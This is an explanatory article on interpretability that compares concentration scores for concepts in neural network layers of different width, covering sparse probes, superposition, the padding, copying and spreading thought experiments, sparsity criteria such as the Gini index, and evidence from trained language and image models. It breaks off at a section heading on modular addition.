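# Comparing how concentrated a concept is in neural network layers of different width

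## What a concentration score is and why layer width affects it

A concentration score is a single number that measures how few units of a neural network layer a concept depends on. Researchers use these scores to study how trained networks store what they have learned. One unit of a language model may be enough to tell French text from other text, whereas telling true statements from false ones may take about a thousand units. The score can be a count of units, a share of the layer, or a measure of inequality such as the Gini index, which economists apply to incomes. Any of these makes it fairly straightforward to compare concepts within one layer. Comparing a small network with a large one is harder because the layer's width affects the score itself, and does so differently for each kind of score.

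### Layers, units and width

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation vector. A unit is one position in that list, and the number at that position is the unit's activation. The width *d* of a layer is its number of units. For example, a layer with *d* = 4 might compute (0.1, 2.3, 0, 0.7) for the token "bonjour", so the activation of its second unit is 2.3.

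The most important units here are the neurons in MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which attention blocks move information between tokens and MLP blocks process each token separately. The simplest MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies the results by another matrix. One common function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neurons' activations are the numbers this function outputs. The block adds its final output to the residual stream, a running sum that every later block reads from.

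Layer widths differ a great deal between networks. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 (to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113). Its MLP block has only 512 neurons. Much of the evidence on larger networks comes from Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

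| Network | Layers | MLP neurons in all | MLP neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular-addition transformer | 1 | 512 | 512 |
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 12,288 | 2,048 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 131,072 | 8,192 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 458,752 | 14,336 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 524,288 | 16,384 |

Each layer of Pythia 6.9B is 8 times as wide as a layer of Pythia 70M. The larger model also has more layers, so it has about 43 times as many neurons in total. A concentration score for a single layer depends on the width of that layer, so the factor of 8 is the relevant one.

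### Concepts and probes

A concept is a labelled property of the input, such as "this text is French". Someone has to supply the labels. For languages, Gurnee and colleagues took proceedings of the European Parliament, where the language of each document is known, and for other concepts they labelled programming languages, parts of speech, and the occupations of people named in the text. (They call these properties "features".)

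To find out whether a layer holds information about a concept, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that sees only the layer's activations. A linear probe gives every unit a weight and computes

*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*_d*a*_d + *b*,

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of unit *i*, *w*ᵢ its weight and *b* a constant. It answers "French" when *s* is above zero. Researchers fit the weights on one set of labelled texts and measure accuracy on another, held-out set. Many report the F1 score instead, which combines the share of the probe's "French" answers that are right with the share of French texts that the probe catches, and is more informative when French texts are rare.

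A *k*-sparse probe may use at most *k* units, so all its other weights are zero. If a 1-sparse probe detects French with 95% accuracy, one unit's activation, with a suitable cut-off, sorts 95% of the texts correctly. Plotting held-out accuracy against *k* gives the accuracy-versus-*k* curve, and many concentration scores are computed from this curve. Its shape can differ greatly between concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons that fire almost exclusively on French, but when they probed for whether a factual statement was false, accuracy kept rising until about *k* = 1,024, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that even this probe detected signs of an unexpected completion and that the models had no proper "falsehood" feature.

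High accuracy alone can mislead, because a flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a control task. Their main real task was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "dog" might get tag 17 wherever it occurs. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with its own hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer improved accuracy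 on the real task by only 0.1 points but made the probe much better at memorising.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, still defines control tasks this way. Studies differ in which irrelevant regularity the random labels follow. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe might have detected only how far along a chain of reasoning an activation vector came from, so one control task gives every vector at the same position the same random label. Control tasks can also be used to correct concentration scores for what chance alone produces, as discussed later.

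### Units per concept and concepts per unit

A concentration score measures how many units in a layer represent a given concept. This is easy to confuse with how many concepts a given unit responds to. A unit that responds to one concept is monosemantic, and a unit that responds to several unrelated ones is polysemantic.

A concept can need one unit or several, and those units can be monosemantic or polysemantic, in any combination. The French neurons look monosemantic, and French needs only one of them. Gurnee and colleagues also imagine a layer of 100 neurons in which each neuron stands for one property of Python code and one property of romance novels. Each concept there is on a single unit, so it is as concentrated as possible, but every unit is polysemantic. For the compound "social security", they found three polysemantic neurons in one early layer of a real network. Each fires on many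 unrelated phrases, but their summed activation separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they tested. A concept such as "athlete" can also require several monosemantic units, because the network has one for ice hockey, one for baseball and so on. An accuracy-versus-*k* curve that is low at *k* = 1 and high a few units later can't distinguish these last two cases because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, it fits both equally well.

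### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When all five features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

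Features arranged this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at cos 72° ≈ 0.31 in the direction of each neighbour. In the two far directions it registers at cos 144° ≈ −0.81, which a ReLU sets to zero. A network can tolerate the remaining 0.31 if features are rarely present together. Higher-dimensional spaces have room for more features with little interference, because the number of directions *almost* at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

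Superposition can lower concentration, because features in superposition cannot all line up with single units of their own, so a probe may need several units to read one of them cleanly. Superposition depends on how many concepts there are relative to units, so a wider layer might need it less. Whether trained networks use extra width this way is an empirical question for later. Polysemantic units don't prove superposition, because a layer with exactly as many features as units could still store them along directions that don't line up with the units.

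### Where single units can be meaningful

Counting the units a concept uses only makes sense if the units are special in some way. Suppose the concept "French" adds 3 to the first unit of a two-unit layer and nothing to the second, so its direction is (3, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes that direction to roughly (2.12, 2.12), so the concept now uses two units instead of one. If the next matrix undoes the rotation, the network's output stays the same. The network reads from and writes to the residual stream only through matrices, so such a rotation doesn't change what the network computes (setting aside details of normalisation). The number of coordinates a concept uses there therefore depends largely on an arbitrary choice of axes.

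An MLP block removes this freedom because its nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the choice of axes affects the computation. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. They make concepts somewhat more likely to line up with single units, but do not guarantee it.

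There is evidence that networks often align concepts with individual neurons. For 21 compound words, Gurnee and colleagues found that single MLP neurons were better predictors than single coordinates of the same activations after multiplication by a random matrix. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied circuits, which are sets of units that preserve a behaviour when every other unit is held at its average value. For subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs, which go into the residual stream. Arora and colleagues hypothesise that the privileged basis explains the gap, and it's the obvious candidate.

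*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) uses "neuron" more broadly, for any coordinate of a representation. Its 9,984 "neurons" of the language model BERT are the 768 output coordinates of each of 13 layers. Counting these coordinates is legitimate, but it doesn't measure the same thing as counting MLP neurons.

### Sufficient units and carrying units

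Suppose a layer has ten identical units that all fire on French text. Only one is needed as a sufficient unit, meaning a member of the smallest set from which a probe reaches a stated accuracy. All ten are carrying units, meaning units that hold information about the concept. Both counts correctly describe how concentrated French is in the layer, and *k*-sparse probes are built to find the smaller one. Gurnee and colleagues warn that they may miss important but redundant neurons when looking for the sparsest classifier. Their results for compound words show how large the difference between the counts can be. Usually between one and five neurons stood out, but each of the 50 best neurons still predicted the compound well on its own.

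A recent example uses ablation, in which researchers switch units off and observe how the model's behavior changes. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make a word beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". Each is in a different layer, and those six layers have 86,016 MLP neurons in total. The researchers switched off all the others in those layers except four that matter on a large share of all prompts. They then measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes.

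| Neurons kept, out of the six | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| The one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Those in layers 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| All but the one in layer 14 | between 0.06 and 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

So two neurons are nearly sufficient, and the strongest neuron can be removed as long as the other five remain. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. Not every group of neurons has this redundancy. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablation also measures what the model uses, while a probe measures what a classifier could read. Other neurons may hold information about "an" that no later layer uses, so six is better read as a lower bound on the number of neurons that carry it.

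This kind of redundancy may well vary with network size. Gurnee and colleagues found that switching off one French neuron in Pythia 70M raised the model's prediction loss on French text by 8% on average, compared with 0.2% in Pythia 6.9B. The larger model may have more units that represent French, or it may have other ways of compensating for the loss of one. A 1-sparse probe could score equally well in both models despite this difference.

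### One finding, two descriptions

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that do addition, both for sums like 6 + 8 and for questions like which month comes six months after August. Switching them off cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in the layer left it at 86%. They report the group's size as 28 neurons and as about 0.2% of the layer. In the 512-neuron layer of the modular-addition network, 28 neurons would be 5.5% of the layer, and 0.2% would be about one neuron. Most of the neurons in that small network take part in the addition, which is less surprising given that the network does nothing else. The share of a layer's neurons that a task uses depends partly on how much other work the layer does.

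When layers differ in width, counting the units a probe needs and calculating their share of the layer can lead to opposite conclusions about concentration. Suppose a probe for a concept needs 8 units to reach a given accuracy in a layer of 128. In that layer, "8 units" and "6% of the layer" describe the same finding. In a layer of 16,384 units, 8 units are 0.05% of the layer, while 6% is about a thousand units. If a probe in the wide layer needs 100 units to reach the same accuracy, the concept is about twelve times less concentrated there than in the narrow layer by number of units, but about ten times more concentrated by share (0.6% against 6%).

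## Deciding what should count as equally concentrated at two widths

Whether a concept is more concentrated in 100 units out of 16,384 or in 8 out of 128 depends on what "equally concentrated" means for layers of different width. One way to decide is to widen a narrow layer by a simple rule and ask whether the concept has become more or less concentrated. If it hasn't, a good score should have the same value for both layers. Three such rules are padding, which adds units that carry no information about the concept; copying, which duplicates the existing units; and spreading, which divides the same total signal among more units that are individually weaker and have independent noise. One can argue for any of the three as the rule that should leave a score unchanged, but no score can stay the same under all of them.

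### Padding, copying and spreading

Suppose that 8 units in a layer of 128 carry information about whether a text is French, and that half the texts are French. Each of the 8 units is on average one standard deviation more active on French texts than on others, with normally distributed noise that is independent across units. The best *k*-sparse probe adds up *k* of these units. The gap between the French and non-French averages is then *k*, while the standard deviation of the noise is √*k*, so the averages lie √*k* standard deviations apart. With a cut-off halfway between them, the probe gets 69% of texts right with one unit, 84% with four and 92% with all eight.

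Now widen the layer 128 times, to 16,384 units, which is the width of a layer in Pythia 6.9B.

Padding adds 16,256 units that carry no information about French. The layer still has only 8 units that carry any, and the same 8 are enough for 92% accuracy.

Copying turns every unit into 128 identical ones, so 1,024 units now carry information about French. But the copies share the same noise as well as the same signal, so adding a second copy to the probe doubles both and doesn't change its accuracy. One copy of each original unit is enough, so the number of sufficient units is still 8.

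Spreading replaces each informative unit with 128 weaker ones that have independent noise. If the gap between French and other texts is 1/√128 (about 0.09) standard deviations in each weaker unit, the 128 together are exactly as informative as the unit they replace. The layer again has 1,024 carrying units, but *k* of them now separate the two groups by only √(*k*/128) standard deviations. A probe therefore needs 128 times as many units as before to reach the same accuracy. It needs 128 units for 69%, 512 for 84% and all 1,024 for 92%.

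| | Original layer | After padding | After copying | After spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 128 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Carrying units | 8 | 8 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Sufficient units (92% accuracy) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Carrying units as a share of the layer | 6.25% | 0.05% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Sufficient units as a share of the layer | 6.25% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 6.25% |
| Accuracy with one unit | 69% | 69% | 69% | 52% |

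The number of sufficient units stays the same under padding and copying but not under spreading. As a share of the layer, it stays the same only under spreading. None of these scores is constant across all four layers, and no measure of concentration could be, because the padded and spread layers are equally wide but a probe needs 8 units in the padded layer and 1,024 in the spread one.

### Why no score of the weights can stay the same under both padding and copying

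Many concentration scores use only the weights of a probe trained on the whole layer. In the original layer, the best probe has 8 equal weights and 120 zeros. Padding raises the number of zeros to 16,376. After copying, a probe that divides its weight evenly among identical units has 1,024 equal weights and 15,360 zeros. A score that stayed the same under both padding and copying would have to give the padded and copied lists the same value, although they are equally long and the copied list has 128 times as many non-zero weights.

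No concentration score can stay the same under both copying and padding, as a layer of one unit shows. Its list of weights is [1]. Copying the unit gives [1, 1], and padding the layer gives [1, 0]. A score that stays the same under both operations has the same value for all three lists. But [1, 0] has to score higher than [1, 1], because a concept that depends on one unit out of two is more concentrated than one that depends equally on both.

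This argument assumes that the score is scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change it. Otherwise, one could object that [1, 1] contains twice as much weight as [1, 0], so the two aren't comparable. A score that isn't scale-invariant can avoid the contradiction. For example, the size of the largest weight equals 1 for all three lists and drops to ½ for [½, ½], as it should, but it doubles when every weight doubles. The overall size of a probe's weights depends on the size of the activations and on details of training, so a score that depends on it is of little use for comparing networks.

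Any scale-invariant score of the weights must therefore change under padding, copying or both. The effective number of units changes only under copying, which multiplies it by 128. The Gini index changes only under padding, which raises it, and normalised entropy changes under both.

### Hurley and Rickard's six criteria

The best-known comparison of such scores comes from signal processing, where concentration is usually called "sparsity". In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) proposed six criteria for a good measure and tested 15 measures against them. The criteria are named as if the numbers in a list were people's wealth. The first four date back to the economist Hugh Dalton's 1920 work on income inequality.

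| Criterion | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving weight from a larger entry to a smaller one lowers the score | [0, 2, 3, 4] scores below [0, 1, 3, 5] |
| Scaling | Multiplying every entry by the same number changes nothing | [0, 2, 6, 10] scores the same as [0, 1, 3, 5] |
| Rising Tide | Adding the same amount to every entry lowers the score, unless all are equal | [1.5, 3.5, 5.5] scores below [1, 3, 5] |
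| Cloning | Duplicating the whole list changes nothing | [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5] scores the same as [0, 1, 3, 5] |
| Bill Gates | Once an entry is large enough, making it even larger raises the score | [0, 1, 3, 20] scores above [0, 1, 3, 5] |
| Babies | Adding an entry of zero raises the score | [0, 0, 1, 3, 5] scores above [0, 1, 3, 5] |

Cloning and Babies are the two criteria that matter for width. A measure meets Cloning if duplicating the whole set of values leaves the score unchanged, and it meets Babies if adding zeros to the set raises the score. Hurley and Rickard proved that any measure that meets Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning also meets Babies.

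Their proof works for a list of any length, and the list [3, 1] illustrates the steps. By Cloning, three copies, [3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1], score the same as one. Now take everything from the third copy and divide it between the other two, which gives [4.5, 1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 0, 0]. This is Robin Hood in reverse, so the score rises. By Scaling, multiplying by ⅔ changes nothing, and the result is [3, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0]. That list consists of two copies of [3, 1, 0], so by Cloning again it scores the same as [3, 1, 0]. Adding a zero to [3, 1] has therefore raised the score. (The formal version of Robin Hood leaves out transfers that make two entries exactly equal, and the proof needs these in reverse. For a score that varies continuously with the weights, this gap makes no difference.)

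The same steps applied to the list [1] give the contradiction from the previous section. The theorem also shows that if copying leaves a score unchanged, padding must *raise* it. Someone who chooses the Gini index because copying doesn't change it must therefore accept that adding irrelevant units makes French look more concentrated.

Only the Gini index met all six criteria, and Hurley and Rickard recommend it. The Hoyer measure, another score that runs from 0 to 1, failed only Cloning. This result is a weaker argument for the Gini index than it seems, because Babies rules out in advance every score that stays the same under padding. One of the 15 measures, the square root of the sum of squared weight shares, contains the same information as the participation ratio. It failed both Babies and Cloning, but someone who thinks padding should make no difference would see failing Babies as a strength.

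Hurley and Rickard call Cloning "somewhat controversial" and an arguable criterion for certain applications. They support it by arguing that if the numbers in a list come from a fixed distribution, a measure of that distribution's sparsity should approach a fixed value as the list gets longer. They tested this with lists of random numbers from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5. Only three measures approached a fixed value: the Gini index, the Hoyer measure and one based on kurtosis, which describes how peaked a distribution is. For neural networks, the argument applies if the units of a wide layer are like a larger sample from the same population as the units of a narrow one, but not if the wide layer uses its extra units for other concepts, because the units then come from a different population. Cloning doesn't matter when every list has the same length, as when comparing concepts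 within one layer. In that case, Hurley and Rickard count both the Gini index and the Hoyer measure as meeting all the criteria.

### Why the proof does not apply to accuracy curves

The number of sufficient units stays at 8 under both padding and copying. This is consistent with the proof because the number depends on more than the weights. For example, if two units have equal weights, [½, ½], and are exact copies of each other, one is sufficient. If they have the same weights but independent noise, the probe needs both to reach its full accuracy. The proof assumes that [1, 1] always describes a less concentrated concept than [1, 0], but for exact copies, an accuracy-versus-*k* curve doesn't support this assumption.

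Curves can distinguish these cases because training and testing a probe on a subset of units shows how much each unit adds to the others. That depends on the correlations between units, which are not in the list of weights. In the running example, copying and spreading produce the same list, 1,024 equal weights and 15,360 zeros, so no score computed from the weights can tell the two layers apart, but their curves are very different.

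Real units are unlikely to be exact copies or to have perfectly independent noise, so it helps to work out a case in between. Let each of the 8 original units become a group of 128, let the noise of any two units in the same group have a correlation of ρ, and let *g* be the gap between French and other texts in each unit, in standard deviations. The probe adds up *m* units from one group. The squared distance between the two groups of texts is then

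*m* *g*² / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With copying (ρ = 1), this is *g*² however many units the probe uses. With spreading (ρ = 0), it is *m* *g*². Suppose ρ is 0.1 and all 128 units together are still exactly as informative as the original unit. Then *g* has to be about 0.33, and the probe needs 8 units from each group, or 64 in all, to reach 84% accuracy. It needs 4 after copying and 512 after spreading. A correlation of only 0.1 therefore reduces the number of units needed by a factor of eight compared with independent noise, while the best probe on the full layer again has 1,024 equal weights.

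With accuracy curves, however, we still have to choose what should count as equally concentrated. A score based on these curves can stay the same under both padding and copying, but such a score still rises under spreading. Dividing it by the width cancels that rise, but makes the score change under padding and copying.

### Number and share in economics and ecology

Economists faced the same choice when they compared industries with different numbers of firms. *Measures of Concentration* (Rosenbluth, 1955) defined concentration as the extent to which a small *number* of firms account for a large part of an industry's output, and inequality as the extent to which a small *percentage* of firms do. An index of inequality may show that 10% of firms control 95% of output, but that could be one firm or a hundred, and competition is much more likely with a hundred. A monopoly has the highest possible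 concentration but no inequality, because the industry has only one firm. Other economists called the two quantities "absolute" and "relative" concentration. Rosenbluth pointed out that the number of firms that account for a given part of output is the total number of firms multiplied by the percentage that do. Likewise, the 1,024 carrying units in the copied layer are 6.25% of its 16,384 units.

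Most economists who study competition chose the absolute kind. Hall and Tideman's *Measures of Concentration* (1967) set out axioms that all measures of industrial concentration should satisfy. According to Adajar, Berndt and Conti (2019), in *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration*, the Gini index fails these axioms, and it has the same value for an industry with one firm as for an industry with a thousand equal firms. But Adajar and colleagues show that multiplying the number of firms by one minus the Gini index gives the reciprocal of an index that does satisfy the axioms. For the weights in the running example, this product is 8 both in the original layer and after padding, and 1,024 after copying, so it behaves like an effective number of units.

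Hall and Tideman also proposed that splitting every firm into *k* equal parts should reduce the index to 1/*k* of its value. Ecologists apply the same rule, which they call the replication principle, to measures of species diversity. Ahern, Kong and Yan (2024), in *The Anatomy of Concentration*, illustrate it with a market of three firms with sales of 10, 5 and 5. A market with two copies of each firm should count as exactly twice as diverse. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) lists the principle alongside a padding rule, under which adding a species with no members makes no difference. According to a theorem in *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020), the only measures within a broad family of averages that obey the replication principle are Hill numbers, also called true diversities. Hill numbers computed from a probe's weights are effective numbers of units.

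*Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) uses "replication" for the opposite rule, that copying should leave the score unchanged, which Hurley and Rickard call Cloning. It lists the Gini index as failing this rule. This is because its formula divides by *n* + 1, where *n* is the length of the list, while Hurley and Rickard's divides by *n*. For 128 units the two versions differ by less than 1%.

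In *Measurement of market (industry) concentration based on value validity*, Kvålseth (2022) argues that the replication principle has no solid justification and conflicts with a more important property. He thinks a market halfway between equal shares and a monopoly should have an index halfway between the values for those two extremes. With ten firms, the halfway market has one firm with 55% of sales and nine with 5% each, so its index should be 0.55. The sum of squared shares, the most widely used index, gives 0.33. His objection matters less for comparing layers, where the replication principle has a practical use. Dividing a score by the layer's width gives a second score that stays the same under copying, but only if the first score follows the principle, so that copying a layer 128 times multiplies it by exactly 128.

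Kvålseth requires that adding firms with no sales leave the index unchanged, while the Babies criterion requires that adding zeros raise the score. Each list of criteria therefore excludes the scores recommended under the other, and neither list is enough to determine which scores to use for layers of different width.

Even scores that respond the same way to padding and copying can disagree. Ahern and colleagues computed two effective numbers of firms, both of which obey the replication principle, from employment in US industries. The version based on squared shares fell by 40% between 1990 and 2013 for the average industry, then levelled off at around 30 firms. The version based on entropy rose from 650 in 1990 to 693 in 2020. Employment became more concentrated by the first measure and slightly less concentrated by the second, because squaring gives more weight to the largest firms.

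### Choosing by purpose

What should count as equally concentrated can depend on the purpose of the measurement, as an example from network analysis shows. Goswami, Murthy and Das (2016), in *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph*, wanted to measure how sparse a graph is, meaning how few of its possible connections exist. In a ring of 1,000 nodes, each node has only two of 999 possible neighbours, so the ring is very sparse. But because all nodes have equally many neighbours, the Gini index of those numbers is 0, the same as for a ring of ten nodes or a graph with every possible connection. The Gini index stays the same when the list of numbers is copied, which made it wrong for their purpose, so they changed the formula to compare the connections with the number possible. The new index is 0.78 for the ring of ten and 0.998 for the ring of 1,000.

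If someone wants to detect French in a neural network by monitoring as few units as possible, padding and copying should make no difference, because 8 units are enough in either case, but spreading should count as a real loss of concentration. If they want to know how much of a layer is involved in representing French, they have reason to treat copying and spreading as neutral, since 6.25% of the units carry the information before and after. If they want to test whether large networks organise concepts differently from small ones, the neutral form of widening is whatever a network would do with extra units if its organisation stayed the same. Choosing that form requires evidence about how trained networks use their width.

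## Finding out what trained networks do with extra width

Trained networks use extra width in different ways, depending on the task and the training. Image classifiers that fit all their training data tend to repeat groups of units, which is close to copying. Language models seem to use many of their extra units for new concepts, which amounts to padding for a concept like French. Small networks that do arithmetic use some of the extra width for new features and some for more units per feature. The evidence is indirect, because none of the studies below counts the units that carry one labelled concept in layers that differ only in width.

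### Repeated groups of units in image classifiers

Some of the earlier evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) trained networks of increasing width on three tasks: telling odd from even handwritten digits, and sorting small photographs into 10 or 100 classes. For each task, they examined a wide network's last hidden layer, which had 512 units for the first two tasks and 1,024 for the third. They kept a random subset of these units, set the others to zero and measured the test error without retraining, repeating this 500 times for each subset size.

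Adding units never brings the test error to zero, so they measured how far it was above the error of 20 of the widest networks combined. Beyond about 50 units for the digits, 100 for the 10 classes and 200 for the 100 classes, this excess error fell roughly as one over the square root of the subset size, so four times as many units halved it. The error of an average of independent measurements falls with their number in the same way. Below those sizes the excess error fell faster, presumably because each added unit still contributed something new.

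Doimo and colleagues also used linear regression to predict the whole layer's activations from a random subset of its units. Above roughly the same sizes, the prediction was almost perfect and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between units. Subsets this large also classified almost all the training images correctly. The researchers call such a subset a clone. Dividing the layer's width by the clone size gives about ten clones for the digits and five for each of the other tasks.

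This kind of widening is mostly like copying. Each group of 50 to 200 units holds nearly all the information the classifier needs, so as the layer gets wider, the number of sufficient units should stay about the same while the number of carrying units grows in proportion to the width. Unlike exact copies, the groups have some independent noise, so using more of them still improves accuracy a little. These group sizes probably overstate the number of sufficient units, because Doimo and colleagues chose units at random and kept the network's own output weights, whereas a *k*-sparse probe uses the best units and fits new weights.

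Clones appeared only when the network was trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and reached zero error on the training data. Without weight decay, the same network on the same 10 classes of photographs had no clones. A network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, also had none, even with 8,192 units in its last layer. It still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and half of its units were not enough to reconstruct the rest. Language models don't reach zero training error either, because nobody can predict every next word of a text, so we can't assume that their layers consist of clones.

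### Units as samples from a fixed distribution

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues compared networks of different widths throughout training. They used μP, which scales the initial weights and learning rates so that networks of every width keep learning features. Most of the experiments repeated little or no training data.

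Sufficiently wide networks had nearly the same losses and nearly the same outputs on individual test examples. Their distributions of preactivations (the numbers that go into each unit's nonlinear function) also matched, as did the transformers' attention patterns and the layers' kernels. A kernel is a table of how similar a layer's activation vectors are for each pair of inputs.

The required width depended on the task. On a set of 5 million small images, 128 channels were enough for a full pass through the data. ImageNet required about 512. For language modelling on Wikipedia articles, the residual stream had to be about 4,000 wide, which in these transformers meant MLP layers of about 16,000 units. These widths are roughly those of Pythia 6.9B and far greater than those of Pythia 70M.

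On ImageNet and in language modelling, narrower networks behaved less and less like wider ones as training went on. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks didn't close the gap, so random variation between training runs was not the only cause. When Vyas and colleagues trained on the same images many times over, the training losses at different widths didn't converge, even at the largest widths they tried. A comparison between a tiny language model and a large one is therefore likely to fall outside the range of widths where they found that networks agreed.

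The theory behind these experiments describes the limit of infinite width, where the units of a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution that doesn't depend on the random initial weights. If 6.25% of the units in this distribution carry information about French, a layer of 128 units has 8 such units on average, give or take about 3, and a layer of 16,384 has 1,024, give or take about 31. The number grows 128-fold, but the expected share stays the same.

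The Gini index of a probe's weights would also stay about the same if the relative size of a unit's weight depended only on the kind of unit. Hurley and Rickard's argument for Cloning applies in this situation. If real layers were close to this limit, there would be a good case for relative scores, such as the share of carrying units or the Gini index.

The number of sufficient units, by contrast, would stay the same or fall in the wide layer, and their share of the layer would fall roughly 128-fold or more. This is because any 128 units of the wide layer are as good a sample as the whole narrow layer, so the best *k*-sparse probe should do at least as well in the wide layer, on average. The limit also rules out the concept spreading over weaker units, because weaker units would mean a different distribution.

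Vyas and colleagues didn't test any of this on concepts, and most of their measurements can't show how concentrated a concept is. For example, rotating all of a layer's activation vectors leaves its kernel unchanged, so two layers could have identical kernels even though French depends on a single unit in one and on every unit in the other. Matching kernels do suggest that a probe with access to the whole layer would detect French about equally well at both widths.

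### Neurons that language models share

More recent evidence covers much larger language models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons in one model have a counterpart in another. They took two models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia and Meta's OPT, ran both on the same text of about 10 million tokens, and correlated the activations of every MLP neuron in one model with those of every MLP neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as matched if each was the other's most correlated partner. They repeated this with increasingly large pairs, up to about 30 billion parameters, to measure how the number of matched neurons grows with model size.

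The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. These exponents imply that as the total grew 50-fold, from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the number of matches grew only 7- to 15-fold, so the matched share fell to between a seventh and a third of its starting value. The exponents were similar for vision models. Untrained networks had few matches and no such growth. The same was true of trained networks when the researchers shuffled one model's inputs so that the activations no longer lined up.

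These figures count the neurons two models have in common, not the neurons that carry a given concept. A model might have ten similar French neurons, but if all ten correlated best with the same neuron in the other model, only one pair would count. The totals also cover whole models, and larger models are deeper as well as wider.

Even so, some of the extra neurons seem to respond to new concepts. In larger Pythia models, the matched neurons fired more often on code and mathematics, relative to how common these were in the text, although all Pythia models had the same training data. One matched neuron in Pythia 6.9B picked out JavaScript from a mixture of programming languages with an F1 of 0.98. A neuron that specialises in JavaScript adds to a layer's width but is irrelevant to how concentrated French is in that layer.

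Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a simple mathematical model. It ranks features by importance and assumes that the importance of the *r*-th feature falls as *r*^−β, with β greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation *s*, the ratio of its signal to the interference from everything else in the neuron that represents it best. The network has a total isolation budget proportional to its number of neurons *N*, and improving a feature's isolation reduces the loss in proportion to log(1 + *s*), weighted by importance. The best way to divide the budget is

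*s* = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1

for features up to a cut-off rank *r*₀, and zero for all others. For large networks the cut-off grows as *N*^(1/β). Only well-isolated features produce neurons that match across models, so the number of matches grows at the same rate. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between 2 and about 1.4.

The isolation of any one important feature grows roughly in proportion to *N*, because *r*₀^β does. If French is such a feature, its best neuron gets cleaner in a larger network, and a 1-sparse probe should become more accurate. This fits none of the three rules for widening a layer, but it is like padding with less superposition, so the concept really becomes more concentrated. The model's assumptions about importance and the budget are hard to check directly, but Gurnee and colleagues used probes to follow individual concepts as Pythia models grow, which the next section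 covers.

### Neurons per frequency in modular addition

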